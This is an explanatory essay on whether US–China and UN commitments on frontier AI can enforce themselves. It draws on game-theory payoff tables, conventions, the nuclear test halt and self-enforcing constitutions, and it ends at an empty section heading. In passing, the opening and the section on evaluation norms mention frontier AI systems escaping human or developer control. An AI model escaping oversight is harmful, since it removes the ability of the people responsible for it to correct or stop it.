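# When international AI safety commitments can enforce themselves

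## Agreements between states that no one can enforce

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it, given what the others will do. Treaties between sovereign states can work only this way, since no higher authority can make states comply. Several governments and the United Nations want common rules for frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable current models, because they fear that such systems could escape human control or help people do serious harm. The two states whose consent matters most, the United States and China, are also rivals in building these systems. Whether either would keep a promise of restraint depends on what it expects to gain or lose by doing so. Economists and political theorists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly in trade, arms and the environment.

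### What a court does for a contract

If a builder takes a client's money and never builds the roof, the client can sue. A judge decides whether the builder broke the contract and how much the client lost, and court officers can seize the builder's property if they refuse to pay. So the client doesn't have to worry much about whether the builder will still want to keep the deal when the roof is due.

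International law has courts but no police to enforce their rulings. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority. If the losing state refuses to comply, the winner can turn only to the UN Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. In 1986 Nicaragua won a case against the United States, which had walked out of the proceedings. The United States then used its veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats the lack of an enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties, and the same is true of any treaty on AI.

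*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes an agreement that no court or other third party enforces. Each party judges for itself whether the other has broken the terms. No outsider decides whether a breach was deliberate or accidental, or assesses the damage, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. A party tempted to cheat therefore weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it would lose if the other party found out and ended the agreement.

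States have a few more remedies than Telser's parties, such as sanctions or a crash programme of their own, but they use them on their own judgment and at their own expense. A self-enforcing agreement may still take work and money to maintain. It can include inspections, hotlines and tariffs, provided that the governments would want to carry them out when the time came.

Outside enforcement could have drawbacks. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from contracts between individuals that coercive sanctions can crowd out the parties' own reasons to cooperate, and explore whether the same could happen between states. For frontier AI, an outside enforcer is hardly an option. The London think tank Chatham House concluded in 2026 that most international institutions lack the means to constrain either states or companies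 over AI.

### Joining, complying and staying

A treaty can fail because states never join, join and then cheat, or comply for some years and then leave. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries, had all three problems. The United States signed but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, emitted well above its limit, and in 2011 gave notice that it was leaving, as the treaty allowed.

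In research on environmental treaties, "free riding" means either staying out of a treaty or violating it after joining (Finus, 2004). Measures that reduce one can make the other worse. Heavy penalties give members a reason to comply, but they also give undecided governments a reason not to join. Soft terms attract nearly every government but change little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged Kyoto's limits too generous, but argued that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty enforced both participation and compliance. Barrett doubted that trade restrictions could provide this enforcement, because restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy.

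Even if a government has good reason to join an agreement and comply with it, the agreement may not last, because the government's incentives may be different five years later. Those incentives could change quickly with AI. In one economic model of a pause in frontier development, the pause becomes harder to sustain over time, even if both sides comply, because stocks of chips keep growing.

The environmental record is discouraging. Barrett (1994) examined self-enforcing treaties using two models and found that the treaties could do little to improve matters in either. But climate treaties need many countries, while an agreement on frontier AI might at first need only two. Rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake, and Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

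### The payoffs of restraint and racing

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, makes the incentives explicit. Take two states, A and B, each of which either restrains its AI development or races. Four payoffs describe what a state can get:

- C, from mutual restraint;
- T, from a breakout that nobody answers, where a breakout is a breach meant to gain a decisive lead before the other side can respond;
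- R, from a race by both;
- S, from restraint while the rival advances.

The payoffs below are illustrative values from Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan chose the numbers instead of estimating them because no evidence shows how much a government values strategic control relative to survival. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | C, C = 2.5, 2.5 | S, T = 0.6, 3.2 |
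| **A races** | T, S = 3.2, 0.6 | R, R = 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs in the table assume that each state values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4, and that the two share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

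If B restrains, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which T > C > R > S. It dates from 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of prisoners and jail terms to make it easier to follow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

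Both states racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could gain an extra 0.7 by abandoning it. If A and B sign a treaty and nothing else changes, their payoffs in the table stay the same, so the treaty alone does not remove the incentive to race.

### When restraint is the better reply

Suppose that a state racing alone loses 1.2, for instance because third countries cut off its supply of chips. This lowers T from 3.2 to 2.0 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A now does better to restrain if B restrains (2.5 against 2.0), but still does better to race if B races (1.0 against 0.6). Game theorists call a game with C > T and R > S an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and the states could end up in either.

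A cost much smaller than 1.2 would have been enough, because any cost above the temptation to break out (T − C, or 0.7) turns the dilemma into an assurance game. The size of the margin still matters because A can never be certain what B will do. With T at 2.0, restraint is A's better choice if A puts the chance of B's restraint above about 44 percent. With T at 2.4, the game is still an assurance game, but A needs to be more than 80 percent sure. When the margin is that small, a rumour that makes A slightly less sure of B can be enough to end the agreement.

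The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, each government already wants to restrain itself if the other will, so it mainly needs reasons to be confident in the other's restraint, such as inspections, open communication and a record of kept promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. Confidence doesn't help there and may even do harm, because a state that feels sure of its rival's restraint can expect a payoff of 3.2 from defecting.

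Scholars disagree about which game the AI race resembles. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, hold that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They argue that a race raises the danger of great-power war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only rational choice for a state. Gan assumes the opposite ordering of payoffs. Since nobody has measured the payoffs, the dispute is about how governments perceive the danger and the benefits of winning, and two governments may well perceive them differently.

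### When the game goes on

So far A and B have chosen once. States usually deal with each other for years, and in a repeated game a player can use its present move to reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with T back at 3.2, and that each follows a simple rule: restrain until the other races, then race for good. A state that breaks out gains 0.7 in the first year. In every year after that it gets 1.0 where it would have had 2.5, a loss of 1.5. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Restraint pays if

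0.7 ≤ 1.5 × δ / (1 − δ),

which comes to a δ of at least 0.32. A government would have to be very short-sighted to fall below that. The threat behind the rule is also believable, because once a rival is racing, racing is the better reply. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, had stated the general condition: a party stops cooperating if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

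This is the main reason to think that rivals can keep agreements without an enforcer, but it depends on assumptions that AI could undermine. The calculation assumes that A learns of the breach within a year and can then race on equal terms. If a secret breakout instead gave B a permanent lead, B would get 3.2 every year rather than 2.5, so it would break the agreement however much it valued the future. A known end date would also undermine the agreement. In the last year, both sides would race because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

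### Limits on compute, and norms of testing

How much a state can gain by breaking a commitment depends on what the states have promised. A compute agreement limits or monitors the chips and computing power that developers use to build AI. An evaluation norm is a shared expectation that developers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and that they or their governments disclose the results or report incidents.

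A state that secretly breaks a compute agreement could gain a large advantage. While its rival's data centres stand idle or submit to inspection, it can train a stronger model, which may speed up work on the next. It is therefore natural to assume that T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, is high. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls on their use, compares possible agreements to find which would least increase the first defector's probability of winning the race.

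A state usually gains less from breaking an evaluation norm than from breaking an agreement to slow development. A government that lets a company skip a test, or keeps quiet about an accident, saves some money and embarrassment and perhaps gets a product out a few weeks earlier. But its rival has not slowed down, so the government gains no chance to overtake an idle competitor. Testing also benefits the state that does it, since a model that escapes its developer's control endangers that state first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for assessing AI models, makes a similar distinction, matching capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

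The match is only a rule of thumb. Test results can reveal how far ahead a country is, so a government that conceals them may be hiding its lead, which matters much more than a failed test. A compute limit could be an assurance game if the governments are frightened enough of what they would build without it.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

There is no binding international limit on frontier AI development. Chatham House attributed the deadlock to what each leading power would have to give up. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The two governments did agree in September on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC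 News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

On November 23, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation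 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

Britain made its own proposal on November 30. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The points on reporting and outside checks are evaluation norms,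 and none of the four guardrails limits chips or training.

Even that much depends on governments that have shown little interest in it. Before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami this December, a White House official said that Washington would press member countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The G20 did agree in September on principles for emerging technologies, but their declared purpose was faster innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that Britain has an opening to lead but needs the United States and China on board. A compact without those two countries would apply mostly to states that do not build the most capable models.

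## How conventions arise and last

An assurance game has two equilibria, and governments can end up in either one. Each government bases its expectations of the others on their past actions and public promises. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how such expectations can sustain a practice for a long time without enforcement. Economists later worked out which practices are likely to last, and the long halt to nuclear testing is a real case to compare with the theory.

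### What Lewis meant by a convention

Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people all do better if they match their actions and can do so in several ways. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. Once nearly everyone keeps right, each driver has a good reason to do the same, and the police have little need to enforce the rule. A convention is a regular behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it.

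The full definition is stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regular way of acting in some recurring situation is a convention if the following is true and is also common knowledge, a term explained below:

- everyone conforms;
- everyone expects the rest to conform;
- people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
- each person wants everyone to conform, so long as at most one person does not;
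- some rival practice exists that people would have wanted everyone to follow in the same way, had it taken hold instead.

Driving on the right is an equilibrium if no driver gains by switching sides alone. For Lewis, a convention also requires that each driver wants the others to keep right, which they do because one car on the wrong side endangers everyone. The convention is arbitrary because keeping left would have worked just as well.

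A convention can arise without a signed agreement. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, on whom Lewis drew, gave the example of two men who row a boat in time without any promise to each other. States can fall into a practice in the same way. A signed treaty creates no convention unless governments come to expect each other to follow it.

Mutual restraint fits Lewis's definition of a convention badly, because the definition requires an alternative practice that could also be a convention. Mutual racing does not meet that requirement in an assurance game with T = 2.0, because a state that races would much prefer its rival to hold back, which would raise its own payoff from 1.0 to 2.0. The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to argue that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. The economist H. Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, uses a looser definition,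 under which any equilibrium that everyone expects is a convention if the game has other equilibria. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing qualify under that definition.

### Focal points and common knowledge

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which influenced Lewis, examined how people settle on one equilibrium when they cannot talk. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked, but the station was conspicuous, and each person could guess that the other would think of it too. A focal point is a publicly known feature, like this one, that lets parties settle on the same equilibrium when several are possible.

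Having two focal points can make agreement harder. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) describes an experiment in which two players divide a pile of chips and lose them all if they cannot agree in time. When the chips are worth the same to both players, most pairs split them evenly. When one player can cash them in for more than the other, an even split of the chips and an even split of the money both look fair, and pairs fail to agree much more often. Talks on computing power could run into the same problem, because equal ceilings and equal percentage cuts are both obvious proposals but favour different countries.

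A focal point helps only if each party thinks the others have noticed it too. Restraint can fail without common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that A and B have each decided to hold back if the other will, and each has learned this about the other from its spies, but neither knows what the other's spies have found. A may fear that B, still unsure of A, is about to race as a precaution, and so A may race first. A joint public declaration would remove that fear if both sides believed it.

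Several philosophers consider common knowledge too demanding a condition for conventions. Rival governments would certainly struggle to meet it, since they rarely know for sure what the other side knows. But a state needs much less than common knowledge to decide what to do.

### How confident a state has to be

Let p be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will restrain. Restraint then brings A an expected payoff of pC + (1 − p)S, while racing brings pT + (1 − p)R. In an assurance game, restraint is the better choice, or at least as good, if p is no lower than

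p* = (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

R − S is what A loses by restraining while B races, and C − T is what A gains by restraining when B does too. With C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, the possible loss is 0.4. If T is 2.0, the possible gain is 0.5, so p* is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), the 44 percent mentioned earlier. If T is 2.3, the gain shrinks to 0.2 and p* rises to 0.67. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but a more fragile one. A government that is 60 percent confident its rival will restrain would restrain if T is 2.0 but race if T is 2.3.

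When T exceeds C, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no p* exists. Racing is then better for A whatever B does, and therefore whatever A believes about B. With T at 3.2, the formula gives −1.33, which is not a probability.

### Which convention survives mistakes

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a convention can emerge among people who have no common knowledge and little foresight. In the model, many different players play the same game repeatedly. Each player sees only a sample of what others did recently, uses it to predict what the next opponent will do, and picks the best reply. Occasionally a player makes a mistake and does something else.

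Suppose players sample ten past moves and T is 2.0. If everyone has been racing, a player needs to see at least five mistaken acts of restraint in the sample before restraint becomes the better reply, while if everyone has been restraining, it takes six mistaken races before racing does. If players err once in a hundred moves, six mistakes in ten are over a hundred times rarer than five. Over a long enough period, the players therefore spend most of their time in mutual restraint.

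With T at 2.3, it takes seven mistakes to end a race and only four to start one. The players now spend most of their time racing, although they would all do better under mutual restraint.

Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, players typically stay in one equilibrium almost all the time. In two-by-two games, this is usually the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. Restraint is risk-dominant if p* is below one half, which with these payoffs means T must be below 2.1. A treaty that lowers T from 3.2 to 2.3 turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but Young's reasoning suggests that the treaty still would not last.

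Young's model assumes a large population of forgetful players, whereas two governments remember what the other did and can talk, and a single crisis can lead both to misjudge at once. The model is mainly useful for raising the question of how many false alarms or careless acts an agreement can withstand before one side concludes that the other has stopped complying. Young also found that norms in such models tend to persist for long periods and then shift quickly, so decades of compliance are weak evidence that an agreement could survive a year with many such errors.

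### Conventions that favour one side

In some of Young's examples, conventions evolve towards fairness. Pairs can divide a benefit 5 to 1, 3 to 3 or 1 to 5, and get nothing if they disagree. Rare random mistakes favour the even split in the long run.

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) observe in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that, in such models, a convention that favours the rich ends because enough rich people accidentally offer the poor better terms. In history, however, the people who defy an unequal convention are mostly those who lose by it. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In one experiment the paper cites, subjects departed from the best reply about 2 percent of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and about 21 percent of the time when it was not.

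Unequal conventions can last much longer when people defy them deliberately. Suppose a population has 100 rich and 200 poor people, who interact in pairs of one rich and one poor person. The unequal terms give the rich person 4 and the poor person 1, the equal terms give each of them 3, and a pair that disagrees gets nothing. The equal terms give a pair more in total, 6 rather than 5. But a rich person has no reason to give up the unequal terms until more than four-sevenths of the poor refuse them, so 115 poor people have to refuse at about the same time. To bring the unequal terms back, about 75 rich people have to insist on them. If individuals defy a convention rarely and without coordinating, 115 poor people are far less likely to refuse at once than 75 rich people are to insist at once, so the poor are at a disadvantage because there are more of them.

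*The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017) gives the example of formal and familiar pronouns, such as *vous* and *tu* in French, which can mark one speaker as the other's superior. This usage lasted at least half a millennium in many Indo-European languages, although reformers repeatedly challenged it.

An AI agreement might likewise let the leading states keep the largest stocks of chips, or spare them the inspections that others must accept. Resentment alone might not end such an agreement, because a weaker state would gain little by rejecting the rule unless many others did too. But governments can form blocs, unlike the people in the model, and a state that rejects a rule does not necessarily end up with nothing. The agreement would be most likely to hold with countries that depend on the leaders for chips or models, and least likely to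 hold with a country that is close to catching up.

### When cheating still pays

The main objection to applying these ideas to arms or AI is that a convention solves a coordination problem. Parties learn from it which equilibrium to expect, but it does not remove a gain from cheating. A driver has no reason to keep left when everyone else keeps right, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each state would prefer to race while the others hold back.

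Conventions often come with disapproval or punishment, which change the payoffs. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that social norms can turn games like the prisoner's dilemma into coordination games. People follow such a norm as long as enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Young (2007) distinguishes norms people keep simply to coordinate from norms they keep because others would disapprove of or punish a breach. People also come to see some norms, such as not littering, as right in themselves, and keep them even when no one is watching.

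Like any other penalty, disapproval would have to lower a lone racer's payoff by more than 0.7 to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and by more than 1.1 to bring T below 2.1 and make restraint risk-dominant. Condemnation at the United Nations might hurt a government, but probably not enough if the prize is a decisive lead. The reply also depends on others bothering to punish. As Young notes, people sometimes do so at considerable loss to themselves, and scholars still debate why. It is less clear whether governments would.

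### The halt to nuclear testing

From 1945 to the mid-1990s, nuclear powers set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, about one every nine days. They have announced fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since, according to Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, an address by the head of the organisation that monitors the test ban. Eight states have announced tests:

| State | First test | Most recent announced test |
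|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 1990 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1991 |
| France | 1960 | 1996 |
| China | 1964 | 1996 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The halt in testing has therefore lasted for three decades without a treaty in force.

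The halt also survived several breaches. France announced a moratorium in 1992, resumed testing in 1995 and stopped for good in January 1996. China tested until July 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain did not respond with tests. When India tested in May 1998, its neighbour and rival Pakistan, the state that felt most threatened, followed within three weeks, but no other state did.

Floyd credits the norm against testing to verification. Verification can hardly explain how the halt began, since the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing before the treaty's monitoring network existed. It more plausibly explains why the halt has lasted. According to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 307 of the network's planned 337 stations and laboratories had been certified by February 2026, and the network detected all six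 North Korean tests. A government that stages a full-scale test therefore has to assume that everyone will know.

Reputation has also mattered, within limits. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 but lifted most of them in 2001. North Korea conducted five more nuclear tests after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it in 2006. Governments probably care more about disapproval at home. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points to substantial opposition among the American public and in Congress to any return to testing.

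The most important reason may be that the leading powers have little to gain from testing again. The United States carried out more than half of all the tests in history, and China only 45. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if Washington resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. C is therefore probably higher than T for the United States, so it is better off not testing as long as the others don't. The halt is also an unequal convention, because it preserves the advantage of the states that tested most. India and North Korea had much less test data and wanted to show that their weapons worked, so they had more to gain by testing, whatever others did, and a convention could not stop them.

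The treaty bans every explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Zero is a natural focal point because any other limit would invite argument about the number, but it is also the hardest limit to check. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of a test by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 1,000-tonne explosion would look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes. According to the report, tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve weapon designs. A state could therefore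 cheat in secret, but it would gain much less than from an open test programme.

This gap in monitoring has now put the halt under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He didn't make clear whether he meant explosions, and Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't either. In February 2026 a State Department official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

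The monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd (2026) said that the data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also could not confirm or refute the American claim.

In the model's terms, each side now has reason to lower its estimate of p. A state would say "on an equal basis" if it were in an assurance game, where it prefers to restrain but won't do so alone, or if it wanted an excuse. Either way, an ambiguous tremor can do some of the damage of an actual breach. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any resumption of testing could trigger reciprocal tests.

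By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, and no state was openly violating it, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors could settle a dispute like the one over 2020 by visiting the site, but the treaty allows such visits only after it enters into force. About 250 experts rehearsed a visit in Namibia this autumn with about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Governments can arrange their own visits before the treaty enters into force. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported in October that the two countries had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, an idea China had raised first.

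## Why some constitutions hold without an outside enforcer

The halt to nuclear testing has lasted partly because the leading powers would gain little by ending it. Constitutions pose a harder problem, because a government that controls the army and the police may gain a great deal by ignoring its constitution, and usually nobody outside the country will stop it. Yet some governments have kept to constitutional limits for generations. Political scientists who study these cases look for the reason in what a ruler expects citizens to do after a breach.

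### A ruler and two groups of citizens

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups, harm both, or harm one and share the proceeds with the other. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler or give way. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join.

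Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign payoffs to this game for a laboratory experiment. A group loses 6 when the ruler harms it, but the ruler gains only 3 because the seizure destroys half of what the ruler takes. A ruler who harms only one group gives 1 of those 3 to the other. Each group that challenges the ruler loses 1, and a joint challenge leaves the ruler with nothing. Each cell below lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

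| Ruler's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Respects both** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Harms A, favours B** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Harms B, favours A** | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Harms both** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler harms both groups, A and B face an assurance game. Each gets 7 if both challenge the ruler, 2 if neither does, and 1 if it challenges alone. They may well coordinate, so harming both is risky for the ruler.

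Harming A and favouring B is much safer for the ruler. B gets 9 by giving way and at most 8 by challenging, so B gives way whatever A does. A can foresee this and gives way too. The ruler then gets 8, compared with 6 for respecting both groups. If the three play only once, the game has three equilibria in which nobody randomises. The ruler harms both groups, only A, or only B, and in each case nobody resists. The players' combined payoff would be highest, at 22, if the ruler respected both groups, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium.

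Repetition gives B a reason to defend A. Suppose that both groups challenge every abuse, whoever the victim is, until one of them fails to. From then on neither group helps the other, and the ruler harms both. If B stands aside while the ruler harms A, it gains 2 now, because it gets 9 instead of 7. It then loses 6 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 8. With δ again as the weight a player gives to the next round, B helps A if

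2 ≤ 6 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means a δ of at least one quarter. A ruler who expects this response does better to respect both groups.

Patience does not guarantee this outcome. In another equilibrium of the same repeated game, the ruler harms A in every round, B accepts its share each time, and A never resists alone. The game's payoffs are the same in both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what A and B expect of each other.

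### What a written limit adds

Groups that want to defend each other must first agree on what counts as an abuse, but B may think a tax that falls mainly on A is fair. A written limit can serve as a focal point. If the constitution forbids taxes without parliament's consent, A and B can both see whether the ruler has broken the rule, and each knows that the other can see it too. This makes each group more confident that the other will join a challenge, even though the payoffs in the table stay the same.

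Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, King Charles II had revoked the charters of many English towns to weaken his Whig opponents. Their Tory rivals gained from this and mostly went along with it. James II, who succeeded him in 1685, turned on the Tories as well, and leading figures from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed acts that no monarch could carry out without Parliament, such as suspending laws or raising taxes. Weingast (2005) observed in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this one.

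A favoured group sometimes defends the other side without having suffered first. According to a passage by Weingast quoted on Econlib, enough supporters of the governing Federalists thought their own party had abused its powers, and they helped vote President John Adams out in the American election of 1800. Thomas Jefferson's party, which included many original opponents of the Constitution, then supported it too.

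### Divide and rule in the laboratory

Cason and Mui point out that rulers can also benefit from repetition. If B helps A, the ruler can harm B in the next round and favour A, so B must worry that A will not help in return.

They tested this on 378 students at two universities. In each group of three, one student played the ruler and the other two played A and B, though the instructions used neutral language. In some sessions, A and B could first send each other a message saying whether they intended to challenge. The messages were not binding, and the ruler could not see them. The table gives the share of rounds in which the ruler harmed someone, excluding the first 20 rounds. The top row comes from an earlier experiment with 144 students.

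| How long groups stayed together | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Eight rounds on average, with a random end | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Repeating the game had fairly little effect on its own, and no significant effect in the groups where it ended at random. Students playing rulers soon learned to divide the other two players. Rulers who tried to harm both players in the first ten rounds met joint resistance 69 percent of the time. After those rounds, about 95 percent of abuses targeted only one player. Rulers also retaliated. In nine of the eight-round games where abuse persisted, only the favoured player resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the ruler targeted that player next. When the experimenters hid from the ruler which player had resisted, joint resistance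 rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

The payoffs help to explain why so many rulers kept harming one player. In a single round, a ruler can expect to gain from doing so unless the chance of a joint challenge is above 25 percent. Messages could raise the chance well above that, but mainly when the favoured player promised to help. When both players said they would challenge, they did so together in 48 to 70 percent of cases. Without a promise from the favoured player, joint challenges occurred in at most 4 percent of cases.

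Students playing individually for a few dozen dollars may not behave like governments, which decide collectively. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance. This removes one reason to doubt that the results apply to states, but the stakes and the range of possible threats are still very different.

### What a constitution needs to last

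Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, drew three necessary conditions from the research on self-enforcing constitutions:

- **Clear and public limits.** Citizens and ruler must be able to agree on whether the ruler has broken a promise, and everyone must know what the ruler promised.
- **Mutual benefit.** The citizens who make the bargain must value the limits more than what they give up for them. The ruler must prefer governing within the limits to breaking them and risking removal.
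- **Inclusion.** The constitution must benefit every group whose help a successful challenge would need.

The mutual-benefit condition means that limits on a ruler can be too strict. A ruler who would be powerless under the constitution may prefer to fight, even if likely to lose. Inclusion covers only groups whose support matters in a conflict, so it has little to do with fairness. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter of rights for England's small Jewish community, but the charter benefited no group powerful enough to defend it. Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290 after barons asked him to do so in return for agreeing to a new tax.

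Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast add in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (2015) that a constitution should lower the stakes of politics and leave room for adaptation. People who could lose their property or freedom if they lose an election have a strong reason to hold on to power by any means. The American Constitution lowered the stakes partly through its Takings Clause, which bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. This protection extended to the ownership of slaves, as Jacobi and colleagues note, so it reassured slaveholders while harming enslaved people, who had no part in the bargain.

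Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which caused repeated crises and finally a civil war.

Adaptation can conflict with clarity. A precise rule makes breaches obvious, but it may soon become outdated, and each revision gives the parties something new to argue about. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, were too rigid. Amending them required the consent of all thirteen states, so a single state could block a reform that the others considered urgent.

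### Elections as a public signal

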